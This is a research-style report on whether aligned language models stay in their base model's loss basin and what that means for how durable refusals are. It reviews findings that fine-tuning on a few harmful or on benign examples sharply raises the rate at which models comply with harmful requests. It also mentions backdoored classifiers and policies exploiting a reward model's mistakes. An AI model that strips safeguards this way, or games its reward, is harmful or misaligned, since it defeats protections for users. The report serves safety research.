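# Whether an aligned language model stays in the same loss basin as its base model, and what that says about how durable its alignment is

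## Base models, aligned models and the speed at which alignment is undone

Developers make a chat assistant in two stages. They first train a large language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which produces an aligned model. The second stage adjusts the same parameters that the first stage set, and its effects can fade quickly when somebody trains the model again, sometimes on only a handful of harmful examples and sometimes on data with nothing harmful in it. One proposed geometric explanation is that the aligned model stays close to the base model, in the same low-loss region, so further training only has to move it a short distance to undo the alignment.

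A neural network is a long fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, and its weights are, roughly, the numbers it multiplies by. A model with "8B" in its name has about eight billion weights. Listed in order, they are the coordinates of a point in a space of eight billion dimensions, and any other setting of the same network's weights is another point in that space. We can therefore ask how far apart two models are, in what direction one lies from the other, and what the models between them are like. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights from one moment of training.

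Training needs a score for every such point. That score is the loss, an average over examples, which Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, write as

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the weights, n for the number of examples, xᵢ for an input, yᵢ for the output the trainers want, and ℓ for the penalty on the gap between yᵢ and the network's output, f_θ(xᵢ). For a language model, the penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The penalty is about 0.69 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one hundredth.

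Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the weights a little in the direction opposite to the one in which the loss rises fastest. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. In practice each step uses only a small batch of examples, so the path is noisy. Huang and Deng describe training as a search for low points on a high-dimensional surface, and the terms landscape, valley and basin come from that picture. The shape of the surface depends on which examples are used to measure the loss. The same weights have one loss on web text and another on a set of refusals, and a step that barely changes the first can raise the second a great deal.

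### From a base model to an aligned one

Pretraining is gradient descent on the next-token loss over a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one case from end to end. The team trained base models of 7 and 32 billion weights on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, then on another 50 or 100 billion to extend the models to long documents. This took about 47 days for the larger model. The later training that turned it into a reasoning assistant took about nine days, including repeated runs at different settings. The team released checkpoints from every stage, so outsiders can compare a model before and after alignment.

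A base model continues the text it is given, even if that text is a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it supplies George W. Bush, then continues with governors, senators and unrelated calendar entries like those found on web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which has had alignment training, stops after giving the name and the dates of the two terms.

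Several kinds of training produce that change. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss but changes the data to requests paired with good answers, including, for safety, harmful requests paired with refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of whole answers, a second network called a reward model is trained to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then makes highly rewarded answers more probable.

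Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal of that last step as the expected reward minus β times a divergence. The divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, normally the supervised fine-tuned model, and β sets how heavily the drift counts. This penalty discourages changes in the outputs but doesn't directly limit how far the weights move. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), pursues the same goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It uses a single loss on pairs of answers, which falls as the preferred answer gains probability over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. A newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces human preference with a check that a program can run, such as whether an arithmetic answer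 is correct.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a restriction that can be combined with any of these. The method, introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes the existing weights and trains small matrices added to each layer. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000. A LoRA update can therefore move a model only within a small part of the full weight space, whereas full fine-tuning can move it anywhere.

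The day counts for Olmo 3 measure computing effort, and they don't show that alignment changes the weights only slightly, because the learning rate, data and objective differ between the stages. Measuring how far an aligned model has moved from its base model requires comparing their weights. The split of effort between stages also varies across models. Lambert puts the later training of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from a Chinese laboratory, at about 5% of its total compute, and expects that share to grow in newer models.

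### How fast refusals erode

The usual measure of lost alignment is the attack success rate. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of harmful requests in a fixed set to which the model gives an unsafe answer, as judged by a second language model. For a freshly aligned model, this rate should be close to zero.

A cheaper method, used in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), is to search each answer for stock refusal phrases and count the answers that lack them. This method can mistake other text for a refusal. In that paper, a base model given the aligned model's chat format repeated the instructions at the top of the prompt, and the phrase detector scored the repetition as a refusal. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) uses a strict measure called the harmfulness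 rate. GPT-4 scores the answers to 330 harmful instructions from 1 to 5, and the rate is the share of answers that score 5. Such rates are useful for comparing models within one study but are a poor basis for comparing results from different studies.

The results of Qi and colleagues made the problem widely known. They further trained two aligned models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, either on a few explicitly harmful examples or for one pass over Alpaca or Dolly, two ordinary datasets of instructions and answers.

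| Further training | Harmfulness rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmfulness rate, Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (benign) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting values differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. For the Llama model, the ten-example run took five gradient steps. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly attributes the Alpaca figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo to a 7B Llama 2 model, whose own rise was about 16 points.

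Benign data did much less damage than harmful data, and extra passes over Alpaca did not reliably increase the damage. Still, Qi and colleagues concluded from the five-step result that current alignment methods make "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. They inferred this from the models' answers rather than from the weights, which they could not access for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Newer models have the same weakness. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 benign fine-tunes of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. All 21 LoRA runs on Alpaca with the seven main models showed a rise this large, with a median of 22 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning.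 LoRA runs on Alpaca, Dolly and a set of coding instructions raised this to between 34% and 59%, and runs that updated all the weights raised it to between 53.5% and 84.4%.

The damage varied by dataset and model. Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, but the mathematics set lowered them by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. Two runs that differed only in their random seed could end as much as 26 points apart. In the runs that ended with weaker refusals, compliance had typically already risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after 25 of the 200 training steps. Cao and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, in English, and make no claim about models that reason before they answer.

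Further training weakens a model's refusals more than its other abilities. Guo and colleagues found that attack success rates rose from near zero to as much as 85.7% after training on 100 benign examples, while accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%.

### Why researchers turned to the shape of the loss

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why fine-tuning damages safety. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model forgets its safety training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness are in tension. Others blamed a minority of unusual examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues tested that last idea by fine-tuning on the examples with the most conflict, those with the least, and a random sample. Safety broke down to a comparable degree in all three cases, so gradient conflict may be enough to cause the damage but does not seem necessary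 for it.

Fine-tuning on an unrelated task often damages a model's safety, which is puzzling because safety seems to depend on only a small part of the model. Earlier work had found that removing a particular 3% of a model's weights wrecks its safety, while removing a random 3% hardly matters. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts the puzzle in exact terms. If safety depends on d sensitive directions in a space of n dimensions, a step in a random direction puts only about d/n of its squared length into those directions. With a thousand sensitive directions and eight billion weights, that is one part in eight million, so random steps should be harmless. Fine-tuning steps are plainly not random, and Springer and colleagues also argue that the curvature of the loss bends the path of training towards the sensitive directions.

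Peng and colleagues studied the landscape to learn why simple fine-tuning breaks safety, how soon the break begins, and whether all open models are equally vulnerable. They changed the weights of aligned models by varying amounts and recorded where the models stopped refusing. From the results they described a "safety basin", a neighbourhood around a model's weights in which random changes leave refusals intact. Chen and colleagues also treat brittle alignment as a question about the landscape, and they extend the question to abilities such as coding and mathematics.

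The approach is also attractive in practice because it needs no new training. Ordinarily, the only way to learn how well a model's refusals withstand further training is to do that training, but distances between checkpoints and the loss at points between them can be measured using existing weights. A developer about to publish a model's weights would like to know beforehand how long its refusals will last, because the developer can't control what others do with the weights afterwards.

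Inferring that alignment is fragile because the aligned model shares a loss basin with its base model requires more than one claim, and each could be false independently of the others. One is that the two models do share a basin, meaning a connected region of weights in which a specified loss stays low. Experimenters can test this on pairs of checkpoints, and the result may depend on whether they measure the loss on web text, conversations or refusals.

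If the two models share a basin, reversion (the partial or full return of the earlier behaviour) could be fast because the distance between them is small. It could also be fast because further training pushes in an especially damaging direction, or because a small change in the weights is enough to make refusals fail, however far apart the models are. A shared basin is compatible with all three explanations, so it would not establish that the short distance is the cause.

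The loss barrier is the rise in loss along the path from the base model to the aligned one, and durability is the amount of further training of a stated kind that an aligned behaviour survives. Showing that the barrier's height predicts durability would take more than a plausible explanation of a single pair of models. Someone would have to give the same further training to a range of aligned models with different barriers and find that refusals last longer where the barrier is higher.

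## What it means for two models to share a basin

The simplest way to examine the space between a base model and its aligned version is to mix their weights. If θ₀ stands for the base model's weights and θ₁ for the aligned model's, each number λ from 0 to 1 gives one mixed model:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁

Linear interpolation mixes the weights of the base and aligned models as (1 − λ) × base + λ × aligned. At λ = 0 the result is the base model, at λ = 1 it is the aligned model, and at λ = 0.5 every weight is the average of the two originals. The mixed models lie on the straight line between the two checkpoints, and most arguments about shared basins rely on the curve of loss against λ along this line. The curve is easy to misread because researchers measure its rise from different reference levels, some allow curved paths, and the same line can look flat in one loss and steep in another.

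### Measuring the height of a barrier

The most common definition of a loss barrier comes from Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They took two copies of an image classifier, trained them with the data in different random orders, and checked whether the error stayed low on the line between the results. Their measure is the highest value on the line minus the mean of the two endpoints:

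B_mean = max over λ of L(θ(λ)) − ½[L(θ₀) + L(θ₁)]

They stated the formula for the error rate, the share of images that the network gets wrong, and counted a rise of less than two percentage points as no barrier. Other researchers apply the same formula to losses. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), a thesis on combining networks by their weights, still measures the barrier from the mean of the endpoints.

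The mean is a sensible reference level if the two endpoints have about the same loss, as two copies of one classifier trained on one task usually do. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) includes that condition in its definition. A base model and its aligned version don't meet it on safety data, because the base model gives refusals little probability, so its loss on them is high, and alignment training is meant to lower it. When the endpoint losses differ, B_mean is positive whatever the loss is between them. The line includes both endpoints, so the maximum loss along it is at least the higher endpoint's loss, which exceeds the mean by half the gap between the two.

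Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, use a different reference. At each λ they subtract the value that the loss would have if it changed at a constant rate from one endpoint to the other:

B_lin = max over λ of { L(θ(λ)) − [(1 − λ)L(θ₀) + λL(θ₁)] }

The two formulas agree when the endpoint losses are equal. When the losses differ, Entezari and colleagues consider their formula more appropriate because it gives a barrier of zero if the loss changes linearly along the path.

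The numbers below are invented to show the difference. The "constant-rate" columns hold the reference values that B_lin subtracts.

| λ | Loss on web text | Constant-rate value | Loss on refusals | Constant-rate value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 2.00 | 2.000 | 3.0 | 3.000 |
| 0.25 | 2.01 | 2.025 | 2.2 | 2.375 |
| 0.5 | 2.03 | 2.050 | 1.3 | 1.750 |
| 0.75 | 2.06 | 2.075 | 0.7 | 1.125 |
| 1 (aligned) | 2.10 | 2.100 | 0.5 | 0.500 |

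The refusal loss falls at every step, but B_mean gives a refusal barrier of 3.0 − 1.75 = 1.25. That is half the gap between the endpoints and contains no information about the points in between. B_mean gives 0.05 on web text for the same reason. B_lin gives zero for both losses because no measured value in either column exceeds its reference.

B_lin is zero for web text even though the aligned model's loss there is 0.10 higher than the base model's, so a zero barrier doesn't mean that the two models are equally good. B_lin can also be positive when the loss only falls along the path. If the refusal losses were 3.0, 2.9, 2.8, 2.0 and 0.5, the midpoint would lie 1.05 above its reference value, and B_lin would be 1.05 even though the loss never rises. Subtracting the higher endpoint's loss from the highest loss on the path, or looking at the curve, shows whether the path rises above both of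 its ends.

Dips in the loss along the line between two models also make barriers harder to measure. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, point out that their barrier measure can be positive even when the line includes models with lower loss than either original. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, found loss curves that dipped near both ends and rose in the middle. They measured those barriers from the low points on either side of the rise, and counted the barrier as zero when a curve had a single dip.

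Some definitions of linear mode connectivity also require the two endpoints to have comparable losses. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) requires both this and a B_lin near zero. If loss is measured on refusals, a base model and its aligned version would fail that definition whatever the barrier between them, because their endpoint losses differ. A report that two such models "lack linear mode connectivity" is therefore ambiguous unless it gives the endpoint losses and the barrier separately.

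### Straight lines, curved paths and random steps

Entezari et al. and Hepburn et al. treat two networks as sharing a basin if there is no barrier along the straight line between them. This test is demanding because the straight line is only one of infinitely many paths between two points.

A looser definition allows the path between the models to curve. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) sets a loss threshold and defines the low-loss region as every setting of the weights whose loss is at or below it. Two models share a basin if some continuous path within that region joins them. Whether they do can therefore depend on the threshold. In the invented example, a threshold of 2.05 on web text would exclude the aligned model, while a threshold of 2.10 would include the whole line between the models.

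Researchers usually have to search for a curved path by training. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the path is a quadratic Bezier curve:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)w_c + t²w₂

The two models w₁ and w₂ stay fixed. Training adjusts only w_c, a third set of weights that bends the curve to one side, until the average loss along the curve is low.

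Searches for a curved low-loss path between two models often succeed. Entezari and colleagues summarise earlier work as showing that such a path can join any two well-trained solutions of a deep network. Frankle and colleagues note that networks trained from different random starts can typically be joined by a curve of this kind, but not by a straight line along which loss stays low. Yao and colleagues found curved paths between independently trained image generators, and between independently trained models that match images to captions. They are more cautious than Entezari and colleagues about how general the result is, because earlier methods failed on some pairs and nearly all the earlier evidence came from small image classifiers. But if most pairs of well-trained models can be joined by a curved path, finding one between a base model and its aligned version reveals little about how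 those two models are related.

"Basin" can also refer to the region around a single model. The safety basin that Peng and colleagues described is one example, and its width measures the model's tolerance to random steps. The width doesn't directly describe the path to another model, because a random step in billions of dimensions almost never points towards a chosen model.

These meanings can differ even in a made-up network with only two weights, x and y. Suppose its loss is (x² + y² − 1)², which is zero everywhere on a circle of radius 1, and that one model is at (−1, 0) and another at (1, 0). The straight line between them has a barrier, because it passes through the centre of the circle, where the loss is 1. But half the circle joins them at zero loss, and both models tolerate small random steps, since a step of length 0.1 from either one raises the loss to about 0.044 at most.

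Multiplying the loss by 100 keeps it at zero along the circle, but the same small step can now raise it to 4.4, so the models are no longer robust to random steps. In a straight, narrow trench, with a loss of 100y² and models at (0, 0) and (1, 0), the loss is zero all along the line between them, but a sideways step of 0.2 raises it to 4.

Real networks show similar disagreements. Zhao and colleagues worked with pairs of image classifiers that contained a backdoor. Someone had tampered with the training data so that a small mark on any picture would trigger a chosen wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues used 2,500 clean images to train a curve connecting the weights of two such networks. A tenth of the way along the curve, the network classified 88% of ordinary test images correctly. When they added random noise to the weights of the two original networks, accuracy fell to 21% and 24%. The comparison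 depends on how much noise they added, but it shows that a path of accurate networks can run through a region where most other directions lead to low accuracy.

Kiss and colleagues found roughly the reverse. They moved a classifier in a random direction, as far as the distance to a second trained classifier, and its accuracy barely changed. When they moved it towards the second classifier instead, accuracy dropped as it approached the midpoint between the two. When they moved it five times as far in a random direction, accuracy stayed nearly constant for a short stretch and then fell sharply. A model's tolerance of large random steps is therefore weak evidence that it will tolerate a step in any particular direction. This fits the argument of Springer and colleagues that a random step barely moves a model along the few directions on which safety may depend.

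Papers on language models sometimes use "same basin" without any of these tests. In *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) compared a model that answers directly with a related model that reasons at length. They inferred that the two share a basin because the cosine similarity of their weights exceeds 0.99 in every layer. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. Hepburn and colleagues' results give good reason to distrust this inference, since some of their simple networks had almost perpendicular weights and no barrier between them, while some deeper ones had very similar weights and a barrier. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) adds that the barrier between two equally good solutions can be arbitrarily high when they are related by a symmetry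 of the weights.

Yang and colleagues have better evidence than the cosine, because they also tested the mixtures. For the pair with 4 billion weights, average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems was 78.4% for the direct model and 88.2% for the reasoning model. The mixtures at λ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 scored 81.0%, 85.3% and 89.9%. Mathematical accuracy shows no sign of a barrier at those points. The result doesn't carry over to refusals, which they did not measure, or to the path from a base model to an aligned one.

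### One path, several losses

Zhao and colleagues most clearly demonstrated that a barrier is specific to a particular loss, by comparing ordinary image classifiers with adversarially trained ones. An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for a person to notice, but in a way that makes a classifier answer wrongly. Adversarial training includes such images in the training data, which makes the classifier harder to fool but somewhat less accurate on ordinary images.

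Researchers trained Bezier curves between two ordinary classifiers, between an ordinary and an adversarially trained one, and between two adversarially trained ones. They trained every curve to minimise only the standard loss, which is measured on unaltered images. They then attacked nine evenly spaced models on each curve, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and recorded the loss on the altered images as the robustness loss. No curve had a barrier in standard loss, but all of them had one in robustness loss, and it was more apparent when at least one endpoint was adversarially trained. Between two adversarially trained classifiers, the models along the curve were easier to fool than either endpoint, although their standard losses were similar.

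An ordinary and an adversarially trained classifier are partly analogous to a base and an aligned language model, since the second in each pair has an extra protective behaviour and much the same general ability as the first. But these image classifiers were trained independently of each other, whereas an aligned model starts from its base model's weights. The barrier also depended on the path, because Zhao and colleagues could find robust paths when they used adversarial training to fit the curve itself. Their first result therefore shows that a path with flat standard loss need not have flat robustness loss, but not that every path between those models crosses a barrier.

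In the backdoored classifiers, the hidden mark worked almost every time at both ends of the curve, but only 1.1% of the time a tenth of the way along. Ordinary accuracy, which was 88% at that point, did not reveal the change. Two models can thus share a behaviour that most of the models on the path between them lack.

For a language model, at least three losses matter:

- The pretraining loss is the next-token loss on web text or similar data. A flat line in this loss means that the mixed models still predict ordinary text well.
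- The alignment loss measures how well a model fits the data or preferences used in alignment training. For supervised safety training, it is the next-token loss on refusals.
- The fine-tuning loss is whatever somebody minimises when they train the aligned model again, such as the next-token loss on Alpaca's instructions and answers.

The term "alignment loss" is too imprecise. Direct preference optimization scores a model relative to a reference model, so its loss at the reference model is always ln 2, or about 0.69, however that model responds to harmful requests. This loss is useful for training but doesn't measure safety, and its curve may look quite different from that of the next-token loss on refusals.

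The fine-tuning loss matters most for durability, because it alone determines the gradient in later training. A person who fine-tunes a model on Alpaca never computes its loss on refusals, so nothing in the training stops the weights from moving in a direction where refusal loss rises steeply. A hill in the fine-tuning loss could slow that movement, but a hill in the pretraining or alignment loss can do so only if the fine-tuning data produce a similar one. Training on harmful examples rewards the answers that refusal training made improbable, so moving from the aligned model towards the base model could even lower the fine-tuning loss while raising the refusal loss.

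Researchers also choose between a smooth score and a pass-or-fail score. Next-token loss is smooth because it responds to any change in the probability of the target token. Error rates and attack success rates count each answer as either a success or a failure. Suppose, to simplify, that a model begins its answer with either a refusal or compliance and always picks the more probable of the two. If the probability of refusing falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the loss on the refusal rises from 0.05 to 0.60, but the model still refuses and its attack success rate doesn't change. A further fall to 0.45 raises the loss only to 0.80, but the model now complies. If many requests cross 0.5 together, the attack success rate will jump even though the loss rises gradually. A safety basin that has a flat floor and steep walls when measured by counting refusals might therefore reflect probabilities that change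 gradually.

Hepburn and colleagues measured such a mismatch between loss and accuracy. They trained two copies of a classifier on separate parts of a dataset and compared loss with accuracy along the line between their weights. In some cases the loss barrier was 0.1 to 1, which they regard as small, while accuracy fell by as much as 15%. What counts as small depends on the application. For a language model, a rise of 0.1 in the loss per token means that the typical probability of the correct next token has fallen by about a tenth, which is a noticeable loss of quality.

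### Peaks between the measured points

Every published barrier comes from a finite number of mixed models. Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, follow a common convention of testing 11 evenly spaced values of λ, including both ends. Frankle and colleagues used 30. Entezari and colleagues report only the midpoint, after checking that the true maximum differed from it by less than 0.0001 in their experiments. Measuring only the midpoint suits pairs of similar classifiers, whose barriers tend to peak there. A base model and an aligned model have different roles, so there is no reason to expect the barrier between them to peak halfway.

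Loss measurements miss any peak that lies entirely between two neighbouring points. An 11-point test, for instance, would measure the loss at λ = 0.3 and λ = 0.4 and miss a sharp peak between λ = 0.32 and λ = 0.38. The measured barrier is therefore a lower bound on the true one, apart from noise in the loss estimates.

How large a peak the measurements could miss depends on how sharply the loss can bend. If the second derivative of the loss with respect to λ never exceeds M in absolute value, then between two measurements h apart, the loss can rise above the straight line joining them by at most Mh²/8. For a peak of height 1 to go undetected between points 0.1 apart, M would have to be at least 800. The invented refusal curve above has a second derivative of about 6 where it bends most, so a hidden peak of that size would require a bend more than a hundred times as sharp.

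The second derivative also grows with the square of the distance between the models if the curvature of the landscape stays the same, so a grid that is fine enough for two nearby checkpoints may be too coarse for two distant ones. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) proves that for two sufficiently close models, the gradients and curvature at the endpoints are enough to predict the barrier, which makes a hidden peak implausible. The theorem doesn't specify how close two language models have to be, so extra measurements are still safer, and each one requires only an evaluation of the mixed model.

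*BUMP*, short for "Brief Unexpected Mid-Interpolation Peak", reports a small gain in test accuracy near the ends of the line, at λ of about 0.1 and 0.9, so its title does not refer to such hidden peaks. Kiss and colleagues also use "aligned" in a different sense from this report. They trained image classifiers from different random starts, and they call two classifiers aligned after reordering the neurons of one to match the other. Reordering changes the position of a classifier's weights without changing its outputs.

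They trained 100 classifiers at each of several widths, formed 50 pairs at each width, and tested 25 values of λ on the line between each pair. For the networks with 16 times the normal width, the mixture near each end beat the nearer original by 0.18 percentage points on average. Without the reordering, the same mixture was slightly worse than the original. Moving the same distance in a random direction brought no gain, so the direction towards another trained network seems to matter. The mixed model gave the same answer as the nearer original on about 9,880 of 10,000 test images, and on most of the rest it switched to the class that model had ranked second.

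These results don't support the idea that narrow loss barriers commonly go undetected in the middle of a path. Kiss and colleagues repeat the usual finding that the barrier is highest near the midpoint. The results do show that a consistent feature of these curves can go unexamined for years, since similar gains are visible in several earlier papers' plots.

Good performance on the line is also weak evidence of how a model there will respond to further training, because interpolation measures only its current loss. In *Linear Weight Interpolation Leads to Transient Performance Gains*, Iyer, Dziugaite and Rolnick trained copies of a network with different random data orders, then interpolated between their weights to get models that performed significantly better than the originals. When they trained these interpolated models further, performance stalled or got worse, and the gain disappeared.

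## What happens on the straight line from a base model to its aligned version

Alignment training starts from the base model's weights and usually proceeds in small steps, so there is good reason to expect no barrier between the two models. Song and Zheng (2026) write in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that fine-tuning typically changes the weights so little that the model stays in the same loss basin as its pretrained model, whereas networks trained from different random starts end up in disconnected regions.

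They support this with an inequality. If K is the sharpest curvature that the loss has in any direction, then the average of two models satisfies

L(θ(½)) − ½[L(θ₀) + L(θ₁)] ≤ (K/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖²

where ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖ is the L2 distance between the two sets of weights. This is the earlier limit on hidden peaks, applied to the whole line at once, so it also caps B_lin. Song and Zheng assume that both models sit where the gradient is close to zero, which is false of a base model's loss on refusals. But the inequality needs only the limit on curvature, so it covers that case too.

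The inequality's weakness is that nobody knows K for a large language model. K also differs from one loss to another, and a few very sharp directions are enough to make it large. If Springer and colleagues are right that curvature bends training towards the directions on which safety depends, the loss could still change steeply over a short displacement. So the inequality explains why nearby models should have low barriers, but it doesn't show that any particular aligned model is near enough to its base model.

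Early experiments on language models gave similar results, though most compared two fine-tuned copies with each other. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) defined two models as connected if there was no drop in performance or significant loss barrier between them, and applied this definition to copies tuned from one original. In *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022), Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov tuned two copies of GPT-2 Large, one on positive film reviews and one on negative, and found that text quality stayed stable all the way along the line between them.

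Rofin and colleagues also tested a grid of about 400 mixtures that included the lines from the original GPT-2 to each copy. The grid points were 0.4 apart, so only two, at λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.8, fell between the original and each copy. They don't report a barrier value for those lines. They also fine-tuned the copies very gently, for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of one millionth.

A comparison with a smaller model, DistilGPT-2, is more informative. Fine-tuning moved its weights only slightly, while a network of the same design trained from scratch lay much further away. Mixtures of the two separately trained networks produced ungrammatical or repetitive text. The shared starting point therefore matters a great deal, at least when the later training is light.

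### From Llama 2 to Llama 2 chat

Peng and colleagues followed the line from the base model Llama-2-7B to its aligned version, Llama-2-7B-chat. They mixed the two models' weights in 20 steps and gave each mixture the first 80 requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions. Decoding was deterministic, so each mixture gave one fixed answer per request. The refusal-phrase detector scored the answers, and each request counted for 1.25 percentage points.

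Only the chat model was trained on messages wrapped in a template, a fixed arrangement of markers and standing instructions. To check that the change in safety didn't come only from this format, Peng and colleagues tested models along the whole line twice, once with no template and once with Llama 2's chat template. Both times, the attack success rate was far lower at the chat end than at the base end.

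With the chat template, however, the base model's rate was below 100%, which makes it look partly safe before any safety training. This happened because the detector scored a repeated system prompt as a refusal, the artefact described earlier, so the base end of that curve is unreliable. Mixtures close to the base model may also have repeated the prompt, in which case some of their apparent safety is false too. Removing the template avoids the artefact but puts the chat model in a format it was not trained for, so neither curve is reliable along its whole length.

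The results near the chat model are easier to interpret. With the template in place, mixtures close to the chat model were as safe as the chat model itself. Peng and colleagues had reason to be surprised, because the ease with which fine-tuning removes refusals had suggested that any small change to an aligned model's weights might make it less safe. Moving slightly back towards the base model along this line doesn't restore the base model's behaviour, which counts against the crudest version of the short-displacement explanation. However, fine-tuning, whether harmful or benign, need not follow this line.

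Peng and colleagues plotted attack success rate along the line but did not measure loss on ordinary text, so their results do not measure a loss barrier. A count of refusals can stay flat while the probability of refusing falls a long way. The detector also counts an incoherent answer as a successful attack, because it contains no refusal phrase. If the mixtures halfway along the line had lost the ability to write, the plot would show them as unsafe, just like a working base model. A tall barrier in pretraining loss could therefore lie in the middle of the line without being recognisable in the plot.

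### Mixing the starting weights back in

Most of the other evidence comes from researchers who were trying to build better chat models. They usually start from the supervised fine-tuned model, so their lines cover only the last part of the path from base to aligned model. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* that the developers of Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen released the final aligned models without the supervised checkpoints they were trained from, which limits the models outsiders can test this way.

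In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) wanted to restore abilities that preference training had damaged. This damage is known as the alignment tax. They tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations, then trained it on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense accuracy first rose and then fell.

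They then mixed the weights from before and after the preference training. This gave a better trade-off between reward and retained ability than nearly every alternative they tried, including penalties on weight changes, LoRA and stopping the training early. The comparison with early stopping is the most informative about the path, because a model stopped early is a point that training passed through. The mixtures were generally better than these models, so the straight line contained good models that training did not pass through.

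A refined version of the method divides the network's layers into three blocks and uses a separate mixing ratio for each. The table compares two 7B chat models with their mixtures. Win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4 judged better than reference answers from a model in its own family. Reading is scored by F1, and translation by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
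|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34% | 36.55 |
| Mixed with its starting model | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55% | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3% | 38.09 |
| Mixed with its starting model | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4% | 38.71 |

The gains are small, but a barrier would have lowered the scores. According to Lin and colleagues' printed formula, the aligned model supplied on average only a fifth of the weights, which would place these mixtures much nearer the starting model than the aligned one. The mixtures also lie slightly off the straight line because the three blocks use different ratios. The scores measure task performance, so they rule out a serious loss of ability at those points but not a modest rise in next-token loss.

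In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) moved back along a similar line with Google's Gemma 7B. They ran reinforcement learning from the supervised model two or more times, merged the results into one high-reward model, and mixed that model with the starting weights at shares of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. For each mixture they recorded the reward and the divergence from the supervised model, the measure of drift that RLHF penalises.

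As the mixtures moved back towards the starting model, the divergence fell by a larger proportion than the reward. This should happen on a smooth path, because close to the starting model the gain in reward grows roughly in proportion to λ, while the divergence grows with λ² because it is at its minimum of zero there. A mixture halfway along would then keep half the added reward with only a quarter of the divergence. The mixtures also had more reward at a given divergence than the intermediate models from the reinforcement learning runs, which agrees with the result for OpenLLaMA.

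The far end of this line is a merge of several runs, so the line doesn't strictly connect a model to its own later checkpoint. Reward is also an imperfect measure of human preferences. Ramé and colleagues warn that their reward model tracks those preferences well only at low divergence, and that a policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes at higher divergence.

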